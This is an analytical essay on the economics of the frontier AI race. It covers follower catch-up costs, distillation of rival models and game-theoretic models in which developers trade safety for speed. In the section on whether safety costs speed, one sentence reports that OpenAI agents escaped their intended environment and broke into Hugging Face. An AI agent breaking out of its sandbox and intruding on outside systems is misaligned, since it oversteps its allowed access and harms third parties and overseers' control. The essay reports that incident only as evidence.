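Spillovers are harder to price, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in about seven months, even though little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has shown that something is possible, others are willing to spend money on it.

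Followers knew that OpenAI's o1 worked but not how OpenAI had built it, so they still had to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that followers still bear a large part of the cost of research. Even a follower that learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months to train a new model.

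Knowledge also flows towards the leader. Leading companies read academic papers and study open models, and they can hire their rivals' researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Knowledge that spreads between companies narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

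Some published ideas are also more useful to a company with more chips. Epoch AI cites an experiment with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a small scale, the Transformer matched an older design with 6.3 times less compute, and with 30 times as much compute, the saving grew to 26 times. If other inventions behave like this, a follower with few chips gains less from reading about them than the company that can use them at full size. But the experiment used tiny models by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds at the frontier.

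### What distillation saves

Distillation can save a great deal of training compute. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute that BERT had needed. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which is correct when estimating a follower's costs, because somebody else has already trained the original model.

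The saving shrinks when the follower wants a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI studied smaller "student" models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. For a given score on a mathematics test, distillation reduced pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training, by a factor of a hundred or more. On a test of graduate-level science, the reduction was only several-fold. Smaller students also learn less. R1 scored 80 per cent on a set of competition problems, a student of nearly the same working size scored 73, and a student about 25 times smaller scored 29. Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across many abilities but not a tenfold one, though it calls this guess weak.

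Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion from Claude. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of the billions that a leading developer spends on compute. The follower spends most of its money on other things, including a base model to train and chips to train it on. It probably also has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because reasoning ability seems hard to acquire from copied answers alone.

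Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

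Other accusations came before and after. On 12 February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google DeepMind reported similar attempts that month without naming anyone, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 accounts. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

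The accused companies have said little. Mint reported in February that the three named by Anthropic had not responded publicly, and Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims. vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg, quotes Liu Bin of the Chinese foreign ministry as calling some countries' heavy emphasis on distillation wrong and unproductive. He was objecting to the accusation more than denying it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. This may affect how much sympathy they deserve, but it doesn't change how much distillation saves.

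Anthropic claims that distillation gives rivals powerful abilities at "a fraction of the cost", without saying what fraction. It also has an interest in the claim, since it supports limits on chip exports and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Going by its own numbers, distillation seems to have mattered much more for some companies than for others. If MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges, each exchange produced about 7,700 tokens on average. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. DeepSeek could still have gained something valuable, because Anthropic says it used Claude partly to grade answers and to write out chains of reasoning. But the exchanges Anthropic reports seem too few to explain DeepSeek's models by themselves.

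### From one training run to the whole bill

Pairs of similar models offer a rough check on these savings. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, 148 against 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute.

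Waiting cannot account for differences this large. An eightfold saving in three months would require the compute needed for a given score to fall more than 4,000-fold a year. DeepSeek may have had better methods than Anthropic from the start, or it may have used other companies' outputs. Anthropic may also have used compute to improve qualities that the index doesn't measure. The training compute for a fixed score can therefore fall by much more than a factor of F^(m/12) between leader and follower.

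However, the final training run is only part of the cost of an advance. Suppose a leader spends 10 units on its final run and 40 on the experiments before it. A follower that spends 1 unit on its final run pays a tenth of what the leader paid for that step, but its total cost depends mainly on how many of the experiments it has to repeat.

| Share of the leader's experiment costs that the follower still pays | Follower's total cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
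|---|---|---|
| All | 41 | 1.2 |
| Half | 21 | 2.4 |
| A fifth | 9 | 5.6 |

If the final run cost the follower 5 units instead of 1, the ratio in the middle row would still be 2. The share of research that a follower can skip would therefore be the most useful number for estimating the cost-exchange ratio in AI, but nobody outside the companies knows it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they still pay for a substantial share of the research. A ratio of about 2 seems a sensible working estimate for a follower four months behind. It could easily be as low as Mansfield's 1.5, and a ratio of 4 or 5 is possible for a follower that distils heavily and experiments little.

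These ratios count two models with the same score as equally good, which tends to make the follower look better than it is. Developers know the public benchmarks and can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside services that can make them perform worse. If the difference is real, a follower that appears to catch up after four months actually needs nearly eight. At F = 3, the ratio for waiting eight months is 2.1 instead of 1.4, so catching up is cheaper than it looks but takes nearly twice as long.

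Customers may notice differences between models that benchmarks miss. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused in January 2025. But they think the open models of summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

A favourable ratio also helps little if the follower lacks the chips to catch up. At a ratio of 2, matching an advance that cost $4 billion still costs $2 billion, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget may not have that much. The leader also uses part of its compute to serve customers. A follower that wants to take those customers needs compute to serve them too, which is not included in the low cost of training a model that matches the leader's score.

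### When a temporary lead pays for itself

A ratio above 1 need not stop a leader that earns enough before the follower arrives. Let C be the cost of an advance, T the length of the resulting lead in months, and π (pi) the extra profit per month from being ahead, before subtracting C. If this extra profit ends as soon as the follower draws level, the advance pays for itself when

πT > C.

An advance that costs $2 billion and gives a four-month lead has to bring in more than $500 million a month during that lead to be profitable. The cost-exchange ratio matters to the leader only indirectly, because a follower that can catch up cheaply is more likely to try and may do so sooner. This fits Mansfield's data, in which rivals were more likely to imitate a product within four years if imitation was cheap.

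The condition is stricter than it needs to be if the leader keeps some of its advantage afterwards. Customers may stay out of habit, or because moving their work to another model is a nuisance. Mansfield found that firms routinely launched products that rivals could copy for two-thirds of the cost or less, mainly because they expected to make a profit even after imitators appeared. Suppose that the advance stays useful for N months in all and that the leader keeps a share s of its extra profit once the follower has caught up. The condition becomes

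π[T + s(N − T)] > C.

Suppose a $2 billion advance brings in income for 12 months, and the leader keeps a quarter of that monthly income once a rival catches up. With a four-month lead, the advance breaks even at $333 million a month, compared with $500 million if the leader kept nothing after the lead ended. Halving the lead to two months raises the $333 million to $444 million. A leader that keeps more of its customers therefore loses less to a fast follower.

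The ratio R does appear in the follower's calculation. Catching up costs it C/R, and it has only N − T months to earn that back. If drawing level is worth f a month, catching up pays when

f(N − T) > C/R.

If R = 2, the follower pays $1 billion and needs to earn $125 million a month over the remaining eight months, or half that if R = 4. Both companies can meet their conditions at once, and then the leader advances, the follower catches up, and both make money, even though the leader pays several times as much.

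Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $65 billion, cited by Cloutier and colleagues, comes to about $22 billion over four months. Suppose that half of any revenue remains after the cost of running the models. A four-month lead is then worth about $1.1 billion if a tenth of the company's revenue depends on being ahead, and about $5.4 billion if half of it does. The actual share depends on how many customers would leave for a rival whose model is equally good, or slightly worse but much cheaper. We can't infer it from the cost of catching up.

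π should be measured against what the leader would earn without the advance, which may be less than it earns now. Suppose an advance would raise the leader's monthly profit by $300 million, but without it a rival would overtake and the leader's monthly profit would fall by $250 million. The advance is then worth $550 million a month, and a four-month lead justifies spending up to $2.2 billion instead of $1.2 billion. A rival in the same position can make the same calculation, so both may spend money that neither would have spent without the other.

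## When speed is bought with less safety work

A developer can move faster without spending more by taking staff and chips away from safety work or releasing a model before finishing its tests. The extra cost of building a system safely is called the safety tax. Suppose 1 of the 4 units a follower pays to match a leader's advance goes on safety. If the follower skips that work, it pays 3 and the cost-exchange ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.3. Matching the advance is then cheaper but more dangerous, and the leader has more reason to cut its own safety work. Most models of this problem rest on the premise, stated in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

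### How a small lead leaves little room for safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

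Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − D, which gives it a chance of success just below s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses

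s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Raising e to 1 lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least e.

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, but it describes only the safest equilibrium, and there are others. The follower loses anyway, so it is no worse off if it cuts its precautions further, and the leader then has to cut its own to stay ahead. At e = 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which the follower takes no precautions, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is again 80 per cent. This equilibrium is less plausible because a follower that unexpectedly won with no precautions would certainly cause a disaster.

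### More teams and more information

The size of the lead depends partly on luck, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ (mu). The higher μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on capability rather than on cutting precautions. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

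The first case is the easiest to solve. With n equal teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own recklessness seldom costs it anything. The formulas for all three cases imply the following chances of disaster.

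| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is never greater when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they do. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a close rival. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on e and μ, as the third and fifth rows show. As in Tullock's contest, the teams choose only once, so none can quit after seeing a rival's progress.

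Adding teams raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

### When careless developers spread

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choices exactly. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of developers that tend to adopt the strategy of whoever does well. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

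A safe developer needs W rounds to finish the race. An unsafe one works g times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but a disaster wipes out its gains with probability p. Each round brings a small benefit, and the winner takes a large prize, B.

If the finish is close, the prize matters far more than anything earned on the way. Two safe developers share B after W rounds, while two unsafe ones share it g times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The safe pair does better per round when g(1 − p) < 1, or

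p > 1 − 1/g.

Safe behaviour spreads only under a stricter condition. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total, before allowing for speed and disaster. Safety therefore wins out only when 3g(1 − p) < 1, or

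p > 1 − 1/(3g).

If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster (g = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, both developers gain from going fast, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. Above 78 per cent, the danger alone makes caution spread. Between the two, developers would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. In a simulated population of 100 developers, those who never took precautions made up 81 per cent of the total at p = 0.75 and almost none of it at p = 0.9. This middle range is wider when more than two developers compete in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others.

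Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because a developer that starts safely has already lost the lead. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and copying restrains unsafe rivals even when monitoring is poor. Han and colleagues infer that announcing that AGI is imminent could make developers less careful.

These thresholds count only the developers' own payoffs, not the harm a disaster would do to people outside the race. At p = 0.3, two unsafe developers are better off than two safe ones, but outsiders might reasonably object to a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

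### Dividing a fixed budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats safety as a use of scarce resources, whereas so far it has been a level that a developer simply picks. In the paper's model, a firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less for safety, so a catastrophe is more likely if it wins. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

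They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. Below that number, firms expect to gain. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and makes it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number but more dangerous if there are more.

A small example with invented numbers has the same features. Each firm puts a share z of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and if it builds AGI first, the chance of a catastrophe is also z. The winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. Each firm succeeds at a rate of zR a year, where R is the rate if it put everything into speed. The discount rate is 10 per cent.

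Winning is worth 100(1 − z) − 100z, or 100 − 200z. Extra speed makes winning more likely but also more dangerous, and it ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the value of its place in the race. The best z satisfies

100 − 400z = U.

A firm that expects a good future (positive U) should therefore keep z below 1/4, and a firm that expects a bad one (negative U) should go above it. With n equal firms, each expects a payoff of 100(1 − z)/n − 100z when somebody builds AGI. At z = 1/4, this payoff is zero with three firms, positive with fewer and negative with more.

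| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, R = 0.2 | Chance of catastrophe, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 31% |

In this example, splitting resources among more firms raises the risk of catastrophe much more than adding resources does. Splitting a single firm with R = 1 into five firms with R = 0.2 each leaves total resources unchanged, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 14 to 27 per cent and cuts the average wait for AGI from about seven years to under four. Giving each of the five firms five times the resources then adds only one percentage point to the risk, but it cuts the wait to less than nine months.

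With five firms and R = 0.2, AGI is worth 45 to the winner and −27 to each of the others, or an average of −13. No firm can avoid the −27 by dropping out, because the other four would go on. In an article about the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. When every firm has more resources, that prospect is closer and waiting is less attractive, so each firm rushes a little more. With one or two firms, U is positive and extra resources raise it, so a firm has more to lose by rushing.

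The critical number in this example is 2 + V/X, where V is the gain from winning and X is each firm's loss in a catastrophe. It is six if executives value winning four times as much as they fear a catastrophe, but barely above two if they fear a catastrophe nine times as much as they value winning. We therefore can't tell from the number of frontier companies alone whether the industry is above or below the critical number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a bleaker result, in which a loss that strikes every player has no effect on when they deploy, however large it is.

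Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. A commitment to go slowly works because it makes rivals less afraid of the future, which gives them less reason to rush. According to UChicago Harris, this may also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them. The executives could have other motives, and the model offers no way to tell which ones apply.

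### Releasing too early or too late

Safety work also takes time, which a developer can save by releasing a system before knowing whether it is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this decision for two companies over two periods. Each can release its system now or test it first. A test never flags a safe system as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. Release always reveals whether the system is safe, and if it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. A company that releases early and whose system proves safe keeps more than half of the market in the second period, even if its rival then enters.

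Competition can make the timing too early or too late. In the examples below, a safe system earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100. If two companies sell at once, they share the gains and losses equally. Their systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

In the first example, each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and an early company keeps 80 per cent of the market. In the second, the chance is 60 per cent, tests catch 77 per cent of unsafe systems, and an early company keeps 60 per cent of the market.

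| Own choice | First example: rival waits | First example: rival releases | Second example: rival waits | Second example: rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 22.5 | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| Release now | 26 | 17.5 | 4 | 10 |

In the first example, each company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and expect 17.5 each, compared with 22.5 each if both had waited. If a company that released early kept only 70 per cent of the market, there would be two equilibria, one where both release early and one where both wait. A company would then release early only because it expected its rival to do so, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At 60 per cent, both would wait.

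In the second example, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Each would like the other to find out at its own expense whether this kind of system is safe. So both wait and each expects 8, though each would expect 10 if both released. Competition therefore produces too little early release, at least from the companies' point of view.

When the two systems are very similar, a company that waits learns more from its rival's release, but the race for market share is also fiercer because it is more likely that both will turn out safe. Choi and colleagues find that similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely when the first-mover advantage is large, and usually makes too little entry more likely when the advantage is small. With payoffs like those in the examples, the possible distortion also changes from a race to the bottom to too little entry as the chance of an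 unsafe system rises from one half. Above about 73 per cent, nobody releases early, with or without competition.

The companies' joint interest can also differ from society's. Choi and colleagues show that a single company's interest matches society's when its liability equals the harm to society divided by 1 plus the ratio of consumer benefit to profit. If an unsafe system causes 1,000 in harm, and a safe one gives consumers a benefit of 400 and the company a profit of 100, the right liability is 1,000/5, or 200. Two competing companies may still race to the bottom under the right liability, so Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages or regulating risky releases directly.

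Early release is useful in this model because companies learn from it and can undo it. That benefit disappears if a company cannot withdraw an unsafe system. The finding of too little entry may therefore apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does not apply to a system that escapes its developer's control.

### Why cheaper compute can raise or lower the risk

Halving the price of compute lets a developer buy twice as much for both performance and safety work. The effect on risk depends partly on which of the two grows faster with compute. Suppose that performance grows with compute to the power a, that the output of safety work grows with compute to the power b, and that the odds of avoiding a disaster are the second divided by the first. If a developer keeps the same budget and divides it in the same way, halving the price multiplies these odds by

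2^(b − a).

If the odds against disaster start at 4 to 1, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 26 per cent. With the exponents swapped, the odds rise to 5.7 to 1 and the chance falls to 15 per cent.

Developers would also change how they divide their budgets between speed and safety. Suppose two equal developers compete in Tullock's contest with r = 1, performance serves as effort, and each values only a safe victory of its own. Where cheaper compute increases the danger, victory becomes worth less, so each developer moves some compute to safety. The chance of disaster then ends at 23 per cent, instead of the 26 per cent it would reach if they kept the same division. Where cheaper compute reduces the danger, they use some of the improvement to go faster, and the chance of disaster ends at 17 per cent instead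 of 15. These adjustments reduce the effect of cheaper compute but don't reverse it, so a tax on chips would reduce the danger in the first case and increase it in the second.

This result is consistent with the one about the critical number of firms. In the example where that number is three, the danger depends only on how a firm divides its resources, as if a and b were equal. Resources matter there because they change how soon AGI arrives. The compute example has no waiting, so the number of firms plays no such role. A real change in the price of compute would have both effects, and they could work against each other.

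The effect on safety also depends on who gets the cheaper compute. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, doubling every team's capability would double a lead from 0.2 to 0.4. At e = 1, this would lower the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. If cheaper compute instead helped the follower to halve the lead, the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent. Subsidies for a national champion and for its struggling rivals could therefore have opposite effects on safety, even if they cost the same.

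In the release model, developers might use cheaper compute to improve their tests. Choi and colleagues find that better tests mostly have a mixed effect, and that both distortions are most common when tests are of middling quality. The likely effect of a fall in chip prices therefore depends on things nobody has measured well, above all whether an extra chip adds more to safety or to performance.

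### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models assume that a developer gains speed by doing less safety work. This is clearly true of some safety work, such as a six-week test that delays a release by six weeks unless the developer can run it alongside other work. Other safety work improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, and a developer would pay for some of this even without a rival or a regulator. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* made this objection to *Racing to the Precipice*, arguing that teams would have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world.

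To build this objection into the model, suppose that cutting safety below 0.3 no longer makes a team faster, because its system becomes too unreliable to use. The follower's best score is then its capability minus 0.3. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can add its whole lead to that minimum, keeping its safety at 0.5, and still win. At e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without this limit. A legal minimum of 0.3 would have the same effect if both teams obeyed it. However, the kind of safety that customers notice may not be the kind that prevents a disaster, since a model can be pleasant and reliable in ordinary use but dangerous in rare situations.

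Cutting safety work can also delay a developer later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose that skipping a month of safety work creates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that stops development for four months. The expected delay is 0.8 months, so skipping the work still saves time on average. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected delay rises to 1.2 months, which is more than the month saved. A developer that cares mainly about speed therefore has a reason to prevent accidents that are likely and disruptive enough, but little reason to prevent an unlikely catastrophe.

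Fear for its own safety may also restrain a developer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that armies have seldom used biological weapons because the weapons are quite likely to infect the user. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* still take large risks, even though they count a disaster as their own worst outcome.

Another objection is that speed itself can reduce the total danger. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, which summarises an economic argument, points out that a society that goes through ten dangerous steps in five years instead of twenty is exposed to danger for less time. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over five years and 33 per cent over twenty. If the risk instead comes from the steps, at 1 per cent each, the total is about 10 per cent at either speed. If going four times as fast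 makes each year more than four times as dangerous, the fast route is worse. Racing could easily have that effect when it takes resources from safety, and *Against racing to AGI* adds that rapid development gives society less time to adapt. *AI acceleration* also argues that richer societies spend more on safety, but this supports growth in general better than it supports a race, because the most dangerous step in a race might come before the wealth does.

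Some people inside the companies think speed and safety already conflict. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Cheaper safety methods would ease some of the conflict. A leader can lower its rivals' safety tax by publishing its methods, just as its other discoveries lower their cost of catching up. The leader gives up little if the methods only make systems safer. If they also make systems more capable, publishing them gives away part of the lead, so a company in a close race has a reason to keep them secret.

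## When a catastrophe would strike every developer

Suppose three developers each have a business worth 100, and one of them can gain 2 by speeding up. Doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses. The developer's own expected loss is only 1, so it speeds up, even though the three developers' combined expected loss is 3. The 2 that its rivals lose is a hazard externality, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

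Some of the developer's gain may also be its rivals' loss, because speeding up makes it more likely to win the prize and them less likely. If all three speed up equally, none improves its chances and they take on the extra risk for very little gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race's speed comes from competition for the prize and how much from the hazard externality.

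### Compute, hazard and the value of a month

Gan's model covers a "takeoff", the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer going at full speed devotes 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

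Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, and a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Both effects limit the delay from cutting research. Halving research's share of compute from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.

The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a system of the current ability in use, k is the danger of each step up in ability, and "pace" is how fast ability is growing. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of ability by 64 per cent. At full speed the hazard adds up to 1.39 over the takeoff, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

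A developer that delays reaches each level of ability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer exposed to danger from the systems it already has. Gan defines the value of a month as the net fall in total hazard from one more month of delay. For a developer moving at full speed, the extra knowledge lowers the total by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so the month is worth about 0.083. That month of delay reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. Later months are worth less, because the earlier ones have already removed much of the danger.

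### Why each developer accepts too little delay

If three developers delay together, none falls behind, and they lose only by waiting longer for their rewards. Gan sets this loss at 0.25 per cent a month, so together they would accept any month of delay worth more than that.

A developer that delays alone also becomes less likely to win. Gan uses Hirshleifer's difference form of the contest success function, with arrival dates in place of efforts. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55 per cent chance of winning against two rivals level with each other. The prize is half of the industry's final value, and the developers split the other half equally if they survive. On these assumptions, falling a month behind reduces a developer's expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Including the loss from waiting, the total reduction is 2.75 per cent.

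The hazard externality triples the value a month must have. When one of three developers delays, total hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. The reduction protects its rivals too, but the developer doesn't count that. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the month is worth at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. With N developers, a monthly cost of waiting r, a contest sensitivity κ (kappa) and a prize that makes up a share w of the industry's value, this hurdle is

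Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, the hurdle is r. When developers race, the hurdle is 33 times as high, because the contest multiplies it by 11 and the hazard externality multiplies it by another 3.

| Forces at work | Value a month must have | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
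| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also raised the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent. If the rule could delay the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the lowest possible chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

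The common rule lowers risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent, because the two forces multiply each other and whichever is removed first accounts for most of the reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 per cent.

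### How much rests on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as scenario judgments. Gan also chooses κ so that racing developers put exactly 50 per cent of their compute into research. This builds much of the contest's importance into the model, because if developers race that fast and lose so little by waiting, the contest has to account for whatever part of their speed the hazard externality can't explain.

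With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent and the common rule leaves a risk of 3.8 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, the cost of waiting and the hazard externality alone push developers past 50 per cent research, so the model produces a race even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk below that level, at 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff in particular.

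The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so an extra month of exposure does more harm. In a nine-month takeoff, the extra exposure cancels more than half the benefit of the extra safety knowledge. A developer whose rivals put 50 per cent into research would then do better by going either much slower or as fast as possible, so no value of κ produces a race at 50 per cent. Developers still race in short takeoffs if κ keeps its original value, putting 95 per cent of their compute, the most they can, into research.

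I would put less weight on the 69 months than on the direction of the result.

This figure requires total compute to grow about 2,900-fold while capability research gets 0.06 per cent of it. Customers would have to pay for that growth even though the models they use would barely improve. The figure also depends on safety knowledge accumulating steadily. If developers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only add exposure, and they would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule. The common rule in the model serves only the developers, since Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its benefits from better AI.

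### One developer's restraint and open publication

If one of the three developers alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals in Gan's main case slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, rivals could speed up in response to slight restraint.

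Open publication works much better in its ideal form, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. Rivals can then match any advance for nothing, so no advance gives its developer a lead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because all three developers share one frontier. Extra research by one of them brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three did the same, and adds a third as much hazard. Each developer therefore balances danger against delay as the common rule does.

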